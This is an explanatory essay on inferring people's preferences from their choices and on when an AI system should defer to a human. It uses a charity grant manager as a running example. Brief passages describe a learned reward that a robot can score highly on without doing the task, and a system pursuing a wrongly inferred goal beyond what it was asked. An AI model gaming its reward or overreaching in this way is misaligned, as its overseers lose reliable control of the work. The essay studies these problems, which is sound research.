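The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the person puts on the future. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(βQ). The algorithm starts with a guess at the reward, predicts how someone with that reward would behave, compares the prediction with the log, and adjusts the guess. In a widely used version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the algorithm stops when the predicted behavior produces the same feature totals as the real behavior. For the weekly lunch-club payments, one feature might be the number of payments made without a report. If the guessed reward leads to more of these than the manager made, the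 algorithm lowers that feature's weight and tries again. Rawat and Rust report that a method of this type correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took in a held-out sample.

The preferences we infer from a choice depend on the discount factor γ, which someone usually has to choose. Suppose the manager declines to spend 10 points' worth of effort now on a club that would produce a benefit next year. She must then value the benefit at less than 10/γ points, which is about 11 if γ is 0.9 and 20 if γ is 0.5.

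Economists and machine-learning researchers also explain the randomness differently. Economists assume that people always pick the option they want most, but partly for reasons the observer can't see. If those hidden reasons follow a certain probability distribution, this assumption leads to the same formula for the choices. Machine-learning researchers more often treat the randomness as error or as a feature of how the person chooses. The difference matters when a system acts on the result, because a system that always followed the manager's usual pattern would correct her mistakes but also override her when she had a good reason to depart from it.

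### One log, opposite preferences

Suppose the last grant each month goes either to an established group (A) or to a new one (B), and the manager picks the established group 80 percent of the time. The noisy-choice model gives

β(U_A − U_B) = ln(0.80/0.20) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

Setting β to 1, which only fixes the unit of measurement, she prefers established groups by 1.39 units.

Now suppose she also habitually renews old grants because the paperwork is ready and she knows whom to call. This habit adds h units to option A without making her want it more. The log then gives U_A − U_B + h = 1.39, so the inferred preference, U_A − U_B, depends on h.

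| Habit (h) | Inferred preference, U_A − U_B | Established group chosen without the habit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 60% |
| 1.39 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −0.61 | 35% |

With a habit of 2 units, the same log means she prefers new groups by about 0.61. All four rows fit the log equally well. The margin of error on the 1.39 is about 0.15 after 1,000 such choices and about 0.05 after 10,000, but the charity still knows nothing about h.

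The mistake can do more harm in a system that pursues inferred preferences than in a copy. A copy would keep choosing among the applicants it is given, but a system whose goal is to fund established groups might also encourage them to apply more often or suggest closing the program to newcomers.

Some ambiguity would remain even if the manager had no bad habits. Rawat and Rust point out that setting the reward to the logarithm of a person's choice probabilities always gives a perfect fit, but this amounts to assuming that people want to do whatever they do. Such a reward reproduces the person's behavior in the old conditions but can produce different behavior from theirs in new ones. By their count, 10 numbers completely describe the behavior of someone who faces ten situations with two possible actions in each, while the reward, beliefs and discount factor behind that behavior have 211 unknowns.

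More observation can resolve part of this ambiguity. If a person acts rationally apart from a known amount of noise, watching them in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to choose which environments to watch, which needed as few as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods did. The charity could watch the manager decide under different budgets or rules. But the method assumes that the person chooses optimally apart from the noise. Its error grows in proportion to any departure from that assumption, and it doesn't distinguish habits from preferences.

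### Every goal fits some way of pursuing it

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the problem is general. They divide the explanation of a person's behavior into a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, the rule that turns wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's intelligence, habits and biases. A reward-planner pair fits if it produces the observed behavior.

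Every possible reward fits the person's observed behavior when paired with some planner. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces this behavior whatever the reward is. More data can't narrow down the reward, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work here, although scientists often do that when they have too many. The table shows some accounts of the manager that fit all of her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three degenerate.

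| What she wants | How she turns it into actions | What a system with that goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (every outcome scores 0) | By reflex | Anything at all |
| To do exactly what she does (1 point for each such action) | Picks the highest score | Repeat her decisions |
| To avoid doing what she does (−1 point for each such action) | Picks the lowest score | Refuse what she would approve |
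| Families to eat well | Sensibly, with some habits and mistakes | Feed families better than she does |
| Families to go hungry | As in the row above, but aiming for the opposite of what she wants | Keep food from families |

If the shortest program that reproduces all her decisions has 10,000 lines, no pair that fits them can be much shorter, because any such pair can generate those decisions. Each of the three degenerate pairs adds only a few lines to that program, such as an instruction to ignore the reward, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. A sensible account must also specify how strong her habits are and which decisions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot more information, though they offer that step as a conjecture.

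The hungry-families account doesn't depend on the conjecture. It reverses both the reward and the planner, and the two reversals cancel out like a pair of minus signs. This adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't tell a benevolent manager from a malevolent one who always gets it backward. (Both results assume a programming language in which basic operations like these are short.)

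Nobody who has met the manager would believe the malevolent account. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as reasonable behavior. A weak one is enough to rule out the possibility that the manager systematically defeats her own aims. Deciding between a habit of 1 unit and a habit of 2 is much harder, since both describe an ordinary person. That choice determines whether the charity's system favors established groups or new ones.

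### Estimating the mistakes as well

One response is to add the suspected bias to the model and estimate it together with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues that does this for shortsighted planning and for hyperbolic discounting, which gives too much weight to immediate rewards. This can work because some biases produce patterns of choices that stable preferences wouldn't. For example, a person might choose £120 in thirteen months over £100 in twelve, but £100 today over £120 in a month. Someone with a constant discount factor would never make both choices.

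The manager's habit leaves no such pattern, because it raises the odds of choosing an established group exactly as a real preference would. If the charity hid which applicants it had funded before, the habit could no longer affect the manager's choices, but neither could any real preference for established groups. Modeling a bias also requires someone to think of it and decide that it is a bias.

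*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites a finding by Chan and others that a person's reward can be inferred more accurately when they are irrational in a known way than when they are perfectly rational. One likely reason is that a perfectly rational manager would choose the established group every time, whether she preferred it slightly or strongly, while the choices of a noisy one also reflect how strong her preference is.

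Another response is to learn the biases from tasks where the goal is known. Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a network to predict behavior from rewards, then ran it in reverse to infer rewards from new behavior. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to infer rewards directly from behavior, without a model of the person.

Schwarzer and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms. In one task, the arm had to pick up an object and put it in the right place, but the demonstrations showed it reaching toward that place without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer than at the start. A robot trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and the methods that imitated the demonstrations scored 0 or less. In a simpler reaching task, the method worked well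 even when demonstrators consistently aimed for the wrong place, as long as the error was regular enough to undo. A reversed planner therefore doesn't prevent the method from inferring the reward when the training examples come with their true goals.

The method needs many examples, though. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks with known rewards, and 100 demonstrations of each. When the training data didn't cover everything the robot might do, the network sometimes inferred a reward that the robot could score highly on without doing the task. The method also requires people to behave the same way in training and in use.

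The charity could try a small version. It might give the manager 100 invented pairs of applicants, tell her that the only goal is to provide as many meals as possible, and make both options equally good by that standard. If she picked the established group 88 times, the estimated strength of her habit would be ln(88/12), or about 2 units. Subtracting this from 1.39 would suggest that she prefers new groups by 0.6, but with only 100 pairs the margin of error is also about 0.6, so it would still be somewhat uncertain which kind of group she prefers. The estimate also assumes that she adopts the stated goal and that her habit is as strong in an exercise as in real decisions. The second assumption is risky because people playing the ultimatum game changed their decisions when they knew that an AI system would learn from them.

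### Acting while the preference is uncertain

A system doesn't always need to know exactly what a person wants. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes keeping every reward that fits the evidence and choosing the action whose worst possible loss across those rewards is smallest. Most existing methods pick one fitting reward more or less arbitrarily and treat it as the true one.

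Suppose the charity is confident that the manager's habit is between 0 and 2 units, so her preference for established groups lies between 1.39 and −0.61. Giving all the money to established groups could lose up to 0.61 units, and giving it all to new groups could lose up to 1.39. If the value of funding is proportional to the amount, giving 69 percent to established groups limits the loss to 0.43 at either end of the range. Lazzati and Metelli use this worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the evidence is for the task at hand. If the loss is too large, the charity needs more evidence before it lets the system act.

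The protection depends on the limits placed on the habit. Without any limits, every preference fits and the worst case has no bound. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) sets explicit limits for a group of imperfect people who share a goal. Someone declares an upper bound on how far each person's behavior falls short of the best possible, and the method keeps only the rewards consistent with all the declarations. Adding people never enlarges this set, and with enough variety among them it can come close to the set for an ideal demonstrator, even if nobody in the group is nearly ideal.

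A declaration that is too generous to someone can eliminate the true reward. A reward that gives every action the same score is never eliminated, because nobody can fall short of it, so Kim and colleagues need additional rules to exclude it. This is the same problem as the manager who wants nothing. The charity would also have to find other people who share her goals, which is a large assumption if it wants to learn what is distinctive about her.

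Statements can narrow the possibilities further. In Lazzati and Metelli's framework, a demonstration, a comparison between two courses of action and a direct statement about value each rule out some rewards, and the system keeps the rewards consistent with all of them. If the manager says that she would rather fund new groups and sticks with the old ones because it is easier, then U_B is greater than U_A, which 10,000 decisions alone could not establish, and the habit must be more than 1.39 units.

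But a statement is also behavior, so the theorem applies to it too. She may be telling the charity what her trustees like to hear, and people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Believing her requires the often reasonable assumption that her words reflect what she wants more closely than her decisions do.

### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

Since no model of a person is exactly right, it matters how much small errors in the model distort the inferred reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors the standard models can tolerate. They count an error as tolerable if the inferred reward still leads to the same best behavior as the true one.

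| Assumption about the person | Errors that leave the best behavior unchanged |
|---|---|
| Always chooses the best action | None |
| Chooses by the noisy-choice formula | Any, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation |

The noisy-choice model is therefore much safer. It works for the manager if her habit is 1 unit, because she would still prefer the established groups she usually picks, but it fails at 2 units, when her usual choice is no longer the one she wants. If the whole ranking of possible behaviors must be right, and not only the best one, the model can be wrong only about β. None of the standard models works if the discount factor or the assumed effects of actions are wrong. These tests are strict because they require exactly the same best behavior, and Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give a similar result.

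Hong and colleagues ask how large the errors can get, and find both bad news and good. When actions lie on a continuous scale, they prove that for any model and any set of demonstrations there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes in every situation, and yet the inferred reward is badly wrong. The proof uses a contrived person whose behavior departs from the model at precisely the recorded actions. Under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, they prove instead that

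expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × (average error of the model)

where c measures how strongly the condition holds, and the model's error is the average divergence between its predicted choices and the person's real ones. A better model of the person then guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the reward.

To test this with real people, Hong and colleagues had ten people play a game in which they landed a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate the players, using all ten players' games, then inferred the position of the landing pad under increasingly accurate assumptions about how the players behaved. The inferred position became steadily more accurate, with no sign that a small error in the model of the players caused a large error in the inferred reward. This is encouraging,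 but the unknown reward was a single number, the pad's position, and the researchers already knew it.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and measure the distance between rewards in a way that can mislead. A reward of 0.001 for every family fed is numerically very close to −0.001, but the two lead to opposite behavior. Skalse and Abate use a distance that ignores scale and is zero only when two rewards rank all behaviors identically. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward.

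The two groups mostly disagree about whether the bad cases are typical, and a game with ten players can't settle that. The charity has a more basic problem. The limit proved by Hong and colleagues depends on the model's error at the manager's true preference, which the charity doesn't know. If her habit is 2 units, a model that ignores the habit but is given her true preference would predict an established group 35 percent of the time, when she actually picks one 80 percent of the time. The charity would never see this large error, because the same model with the wrong preference predicts 80 percent and fits the log perfectly.

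### Wants and beliefs

A choice also depends on what the person expects to happen. In an August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust explain that one can't infer both preferences and beliefs from behavior without strong assumptions about at least one of them.

When the goal is obvious, researchers can assume it and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game and inferred what the players believed about serving in different directions. More often, economists assume that beliefs are correct, an assumption they call *rational expectations*, and infer the preferences. Methods that work directly from recorded outcomes, without a separate model of what people expect, implicitly rely on the same assumption.

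That assumption would matter for the 5 points that the manager takes off first-time applicants. She may dislike dealing with new groups, or she may believe their projects fail more often. Suppose new groups in fact succeed as often as established ones. If the penalty comes from a false belief, a system that served her goal with the right facts would drop it. A method that assumes she already knows the facts has to attribute the whole penalty to dislike, so a system built with that method would keep it.

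Economists often also fix the value of one option in each situation, for example by scoring a refusal as zero. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". A manager who refuses a request may have to make an unpleasant telephone call. If the model leaves that out, it can fit her log perfectly and still mispredict what she would do if someone else made those telephone calls. Some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the log, and economists have worked out conditions for identifying them.

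These models can forecast well when their assumptions are about right. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which a model fitted only to the control group accurately predicted how the treated group's behavior would change. Such results are good evidence that a model captures how people respond to new conditions, but not that people are better off with what they choose.

### Choice and welfare

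The economist Amartya Sen objected that choices reflect too many motives to measure a person's welfare. People sometimes act out of what he called commitment, doing what they think is right even though it makes them worse off. The manager might fund the group with the best application even though its leader has been rude to her. Her choice reveals her idea of fairness but little about what she enjoys.

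Sen also gave examples of choices that look inconsistent but are reasonable. A polite guest takes an apple when the bowl holds two but declines the last one. If a method records only "apple" and "no apple", these choices contradict each other, and the only way to remove the contradiction is to describe the declined apple as "the last apple". Someone has to decide which descriptions are allowed, because if every difference counts, no set of choices can be inconsistent.

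Commitment is less of a problem for a charity than for an economist measuring welfare, because the charity wants the manager's judgment about grants, including her sense of fairness, and doesn't need to know what makes her happy. Mistakes are a problem for both, because they can lead people to choose things they don't want. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step in front of a car because they looked left when the traffic was coming from the right.

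Bernheim and Rangel's solution is to rely on a person's choices only where those choices agree. Roughly, A is better than B for a person if they never choose B when A is available, however the options are presented. Where the choices conflict, the method gives no ranking, unless one can discard some of them because there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Applied strictly, the method gives no ranking for a manager who picks established groups 80 percent of the time, because she sometimes picks a new group when an established one is available. The charity could discard decisions from rushed weeks, on the grounds that she hadn't read the applications, and see whether the rest agree. It would then be assuming that her choices in quiet weeks show what she wants, which the choices themselves can't prove.

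So this approach, like every alternative, needs a normative assumption. The noisy-choice model assumes that the more people want something, the more often they choose it. Behavioral cloning makes no claim about what the manager wants, but a charity that uses it to award grants assumes that her decisions are worth repeating as she made them. That assumption is often safer, because a model that copies her decisions can't pursue a wrongly inferred goal by methods she never used.

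The charity has to make an assumption, but it can check which of the system's proposals depend on that assumption. It could run the system once assuming a habit of 0 units and again assuming a habit of 2. If the system proposes borrowing the wholesaler's cold storage both times, the size of the habit makes no difference to that proposal. If it funds an established group in one run and a new group in the other, the manager should decide.

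## When should the system ask instead of imitating?

A system should ask when the expected loss from its best unaided decision is greater than the loss from asking. *Deferral* means handing a case to the principal instead of deciding it.

Suppose a wrong approval costs the charity £1,000, a wrong refusal costs £200, and asking the manager a question takes £20 of her time. Let p be the probability that she would approve a request.

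| Action | Expected loss | If p = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 1,000 × (1 − p) | £400 |
| Refuse | 200 × p | £120 |
| Ask | 20 | £20 |

Approving is cheaper than asking only if p is above 98 percent, and refusing is cheaper only if p is below 10 percent. In between, the copy should ask. If it couldn't ask, it would approve when p is above 83 percent and refuse when p is below that. Its expected loss would be greatest at 83 percent, about £167, so a question that cost more than that would never be worth asking.

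Here is what the rule would do with a year's 250 requests if they fell into three groups.

| Requests | Chance she would approve | Best action | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | Approve | £1,000 |
| 80 | 60% | Ask | £1,600 |
| 70 | 5% | Refuse | £700 |

The total is £3,300. Asking about every request would cost £5,000. Never asking would cost £11,300, because the copy would refuse all 80 doubtful requests, 48 of which she would have approved.

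This is a version of Chow's rule, which engineers devised for pattern recognition. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the form for two possible answers when either kind of error has a loss of 1 and asking has a loss of c. The system answers yes when p is above 1 − c, answers no when p is below c, and asks in between. If c is 0.2, the system answers yes whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, so it only has to establish that p is above 0.8.

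*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the system declines to answer at each setting. Suppose the charity lowers the largest acceptable chance of error from 5 to 4 percent, and the copy then asks about 20 more requests. Each of those had a 4 to 5 percent chance of error, so asking avoids about 0.9 errors.

The same reasoning applies to questions about facts. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) defines the value of a question as the expected value of the best decision after the answer, minus the value of the best decision now, minus a penalty for asking. A question can't have a positive value if its answer wouldn't change what the system believes, is allowed to do or would choose. For example, if the copy would refuse the food bank whatever the terms of its lease, it shouldn't ask about the lease.

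Many systems ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, object that developers have to retune that level for each task, and that it does not account for the stakes. They compared it with their own method, which weighs the expected gain from a question against the burden on the user. Across four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives.

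### What the rule needs

The probabilities have to be *calibrated*, meaning that the manager would approve 98 percent of the requests to which the copy gives a 98 percent chance of approval. If the copy gives 99 percent when the true figure is 90 percent, each approval loses £100 on average instead of the expected £10. Asking would have cost £20.

Calibration is hard to check for probabilities this close to certainty. To be 95 percent confident that she would approve more than 98 percent of such requests, the charity would need to see about 150 of them with no refusals, but it has only about 250 decisions of any kind from 2025.

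The rule also depends on choosing the right target for the copy to match. Suppose the manager approves a certain kind of request 60 percent of the time, depending on her mood. If the target is whatever she would decide that day, the copy will pay £20 for an answer that is partly chance and then treat it as correct.

If the target is her considered judgment, p becomes the probability that she would approve with enough time and information. On the Friday before Christmas, a copy might estimate a 95 percent chance that she would refuse the food bank's freezer, and so refuse it without asking. The same copy might estimate a 50 percent chance that she would approve it if she had a free afternoon to consider it, in which case it should ask.

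A considered answer costs more, though. If her afternoon is worth £150, asking is worthwhile only when p is between 75 and 85 percent. The charity would also need a sample of decisions she made without hurry, because calibrating the copy on her ordinary log makes its probabilities reliable only for her ordinary decisions.

### When a confident copy is wrong

A copy's confidence depends on how consistently the log points to one answer, so the copy can be confident and wrong when the log is biased, is out of date or doesn't cover the case. A larger log only increases the copy's confidence in the manager's 5-point penalty for first-time applicants. If she changed her mind about late reports in January 2026, a copy trained on her decisions through 2025 will be just as confident as before.

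When a case is unlike any in the log, many models extend the nearest pattern just as confidently. Under the scoring rule fitted earlier, a group with 30 on-time reports that asks for £50,000 scores 60 − 150 + 150 = 60, far above the cut-off of 35. If the copy uses logistic regression to turn scores into probabilities, it will be highly confident about this request even if nobody has asked the charity for more than £15,000.

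Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, therefore distinguish two reasons to decline a case. In *ambiguity rejection*, the model can't recover the right answer from the facts it has, perhaps because a fact is missing or the model is too simple. More data may not help. In *novelty rejection*, the case is too unlike the training cases. Developers can add a separate filter to any model to check for novelty before the case reaches the model. But a filter that only compares cases can't detect when a familiar kind of request is a close call, so the charity would need both the filter and the cut-offs on p.

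The table lists four reasons to ask even when the copy is confident.

| When to ask | Example | Why confidence is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The case is unfamiliar | A request on the morning after a flood | The log contains nothing like it |
| A mistake would be very costly or permanent | A £50,000 building grant | Errors too rare to appear in the log can still be too expensive |
| The manager's standards may have changed | She has overruled the copy three times this month | The log shows how she used to decide |
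| Her past choices conflict with a stated rule | The charity's policy is to treat new groups equally, but she marks them down | Her considered judgment might follow either one |

The cost of a mistake depends on whether anyone can undo it. If the manager reviews approvals before the money goes out, and canceling one costs only £100, the copy can approve at a probability of 80 percent instead of 98. If a wrong approval would cost £50,000, the cut-off rises to 99.96 percent. Confirming that reliability would take about 7,500 requests without a refusal, so the charity should send every such request to the manager, whatever probability the copy reports.

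To detect changes in the manager's standards, the copy has to send her some requests that it would decide itself under the basic rule. At a cost of £500, the charity could have her decide 25 requests chosen at random from those the copy gives more than a 98 percent chance of approval. If those probabilities are accurate, she will refuse three or more of the 25 at most about 1.3 percent of the time.

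When a person's choices conflict with their rules, the copy may need to ask a broader question. Suppose a first-time applicant scores 33 with the 5-point penalty for new groups and 38 without it. It would be better for the copy to ask whether new groups should lose 5 points at all than whether to approve this applicant, because the answer would settle every similar request.

### Learning whose answer to use

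Chow's rule compares the system's expected loss with a fixed cost of asking. *Learning to defer* also considers how likely the person is to be right. As Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, explain the standard version, the system should defer when

P(person is right | case) ≥ P(system's best answer is right | case)

The person may be more reliable on some cases because they know things the system doesn't. To learn the rule, developers give the model one extra output, "defer", beside the possible answers. Training minimizes

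−log p(correct answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer)

Each case therefore pushes the model toward the correct answer, and also toward deferring if the person got that case right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimizing this loss gives the best division of cases between the model and the person.

The method needs a correct answer that doesn't depend on the person's decision. If the charity counted whatever the manager decided as correct, she would be right every time and the copy would defer every request to her. Project results could supply some correct answers, but only for requests she approved. Decisions she made without rushing could supply others.

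Most systems that learn to defer assume that the person is equally reliable at all times. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that also uses the person's recent accuracy, which it can measure only on the cases it deferred. In tests on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, it was more accurate than standard learning to defer, although the experts were simulated. For the grants office, the result suggests holding a doubtful request until January if it can wait, rather than asking about it during the Christmas rush.

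A system that learns only from the cases it defers can also become overconfident and stay that way. Suppose a copy's first three decisions on minibus requests match the manager's by luck. If the copy then estimates that it is always right about minibuses, it will stop deferring those requests and won't receive the manager's decisions it needs to correct that estimate.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) solves this by having the system act on a pessimistic estimate of its own accuracy. A system that has been right three times out of three could still have an accuracy as low as 37 percent (at 95 percent confidence), so it would keep asking until it had better evidence. The paper proves that the extra loss from learning this way grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases, as long as the accuracies are not too close to the cut-off. The proof assumes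 that the person's answers are always correct.

### Asking when plausible models disagree

Several rules may explain the manager's past decisions equally well and still disagree about the next request. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) uses that disagreement to decide when to ask. It starts with a large set of candidate models of the person and weights each by how well that model has predicted the person's decisions. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any well-supported model gives that action, and takes the action with that probability. It asks the person with the remaining probability.

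| | Approve | Refuse | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.20 | |
| Model C | 0.60 | 0.40 | |
| Imitator | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

If all three models gave approval a probability of 0.90, the imitator would never ask. It would approve about nine in ten such requests and refuse the rest at random, just as the manager does. Under Chow's rule with the charity's costs, the system would ask about every one. The imitator is designed to reproduce her behavior, including its inconsistency, so its questions serve only to identify her habits. If the charity wants her considered judgment, the system has to ask more often.

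Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. For each client, the agent has a separate probability of wanting each of four features, such as a Michelin star. The imitator starts with about half a million candidate models of the agent. A client quits if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the agent for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Three in eight steps involved a client request, so the imitator asked for help on roughly 4 percent of requests.

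The chance of asking falls toward zero, and the imitator's choices converge on the person's with high probability. Events that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge also stay unlikely under the imitator. These guarantees hold for an imitator that gets only one run, while most other theory, including the theory behind DAgger, assumes that the task restarts regularly.

In exchange, the limit on how much the system asks is very loose. The designer chooses a number α, which sets how poorly supported a model can be and still count. If the true model starts with weight w, the probability that it always counts is at least 1 − α/w. With w at 1 in 1,000 and α at 1 in 100,000, that is 99 percent. The limit on asking (strictly, on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking) is proportional to 1/α³, and here it is about 5 × 10¹⁹. The travel agent's imitator did far better than its guarantee,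 and any practical use would depend on that happening again.

The proofs also assume that one of the candidate models is exactly right, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. If the manager relies on news about an applicant's treasurer and no candidate model includes such news, the models may all agree on the wrong answer, in which case the imitator won't ask. The guarantee about unlikely events also assumes that an action has the same effects whether the manager or the imitator chooses it. That assumption would fail if applicants behaved differently once they knew a program was deciding.

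### Asking about unfamiliar cases

A system that must avoid irreparable mistakes may need to keep asking for help indefinitely. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner whose decisions each carry some chance of catastrophe. It can ask a mentor about any case and gets no other feedback. They prove that if the share of cases it asks about falls to zero, then in the worst case it becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would.

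The proof uses many kinds of case, and knowing the answer for one kind doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds and the learner asks about 100 of them. Over 10,000 cases, it will have to guess about 9,000 times, and with two possible actions, about 4,500 of those guesses will be wrong. If each wrong guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all 10,000 cases is about 1 percent.

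Both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of cases that need a question can fall to zero under these conditions:

- The mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples.
- What the mentor did in a similar case is nearly as safe as what the mentor would do in this one, and the difference shrinks as the cases become more alike.
- For some families of rules, new cases must also not be concentrated in too narrow a range.

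The learner in their proof asks the mentor about a few randomly chosen cases and uses the answers to drop rules that predict the mentor badly, which limits how many mistakes it makes. Before giving an answer, it also checks whether the mentor gave the same answer when asked about a similar enough case, and asks the mentor if not. This limits how bad each mistake can be. Neither kind of question depends on how confident the learner is.

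*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to tasks where each decision affects later cases and the learner can never start over. The learner begins with any method that would do well if mistakes could be repaired. It takes the method's suggestion if the mentor gave the same answer in a close enough earlier case, and otherwise asks the mentor. The more cases are planned, the closer the earlier case must be. Over a long enough run, the learner gets almost as much reward per step as the mentor and rarely has to ask.

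It can take a very long time for the system's questions to become rare. If four numbers describe each case, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of cases where it asks falls in proportion to T^(−1/10), where T is the number of cases, so halving that limit takes about 1,000 times as many cases. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this is slow and suggest that starting from existing data could help considerably. The charity has 1,000 old decisions to start from.

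They also assume that the learner can measure perfectly how unfamiliar a case is, which no current method can do. A request made the morning after a flood may have an ordinary amount, an ordinary purpose and an applicant with a good record, so its form would closely match dozens of old requests. The copy could detect that the case is new only if the charity recorded the emergency.

### Setting the cut-off from past decisions

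*Conformal prediction* offers a guarantee without requiring calibrated probabilities. The charity could take 99 recent decisions not used in training and note the probability that the copy gave to the manager's decision each time. To be right on 95 percent of new requests, it would use the fifth-lowest of these probabilities as the cut-off, say 0.12. For each new request, the copy then lists every decision with a probability of at least 0.12. It makes the decision itself if only one is listed and asks the manager if both are.

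On average, the list will contain the manager's decision at least 95 percent of the time if new requests come from the same mix as the 99. This holds even if the copy is badly overconfident. Such a copy gives very low probabilities to some of her actual decisions, which lowers the cut-off and makes the system ask more often.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applies the method to robots that use a language model to plan. The robots completed tasks at the rate the user had specified and needed 10 to 24 percent less human help than they did with methods that had no guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the text given to the language model fully describes the robot's surroundings, the robot can carry out the plan, and the person helps faithfully.

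For the charity, the main weakness is that 95 percent is an average over all requests. If one request in five came from a new group, the copy could reach that average by being right on 99 percent of requests from established groups and only 79 percent of those from new ones. The basic method also counts wrong approvals and wrong refusals equally, though here one is five times as bad as the other. And it gives no warning when the mix of requests changes, so it can't replace the check for unfamiliar cases.

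### Several systems asking one person

So far a question has cost £20, but if the manager also has agents handling purchases and hiring, one agent's question delays the others' questions. Wang, Liu and Wang model this situation in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (October 2026). Each agent needs one missing piece of information to finish its task. It can search the records, get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer, or ask the person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. An agent can keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

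An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. In one example, adding one unit of work changes the best first step from searching to asking, and the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50 to 75 percent. Letting agents withdraw questions can also increase the number the person answers while lowering the total cost. A charity therefore shouldn't judge its agents only by how seldom they ask.

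An agent also can't calculate the priority of its own question. In another example, task A is urgent, but the records probably contain the answer. Task B is less urgent, and the records probably don't contain the answer. Only the person can answer the question for task C. The table shows the expected total cost.

| Tasks waiting | Person answers A first | Person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
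| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

Adding C reverses the best order for A and B. While the person answers B, A's agent will probably find its own answer, which leaves the person free for C.

Finding the best plan for many tasks takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from pairs of tasks. For each pair, they calculate how much greater the total loss is when the tasks share one person than when each has its own, and call this the pairwise price of shared attention. Suppose the manager is available every other day on average, and each day of delay adds a loss of 4 on one task and 1 on the other. If both tasks need only her answer, she should start with the task that loses 4 a day. The other then waits two extra days on average, so the price is 2.

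In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy based on these prices cost 0.07 percent more than the best possible on average, and 18 to 31 percent less than three simple rules, one of which was to ask about everything, most urgent first. It cost only 2.3 percent less than a policy that ignored the sharing when there were four tasks, but 12.1 percent less when there were 48. In a trial where language models did the work, prices helped most when the person was seldom available and searching was expensive. They saved 11 percent under those conditions, but the saving varied widely across only ten sets of tasks.

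Wang and colleagues assume that agents never act on a guess, whereas a copy of the manager guesses whenever it decides alone. Saketos and colleagues allow guessing and use a single queue of questions. Their system asks when the expected loss from a mistake is greater than the combined burden of the question and the delay it causes.

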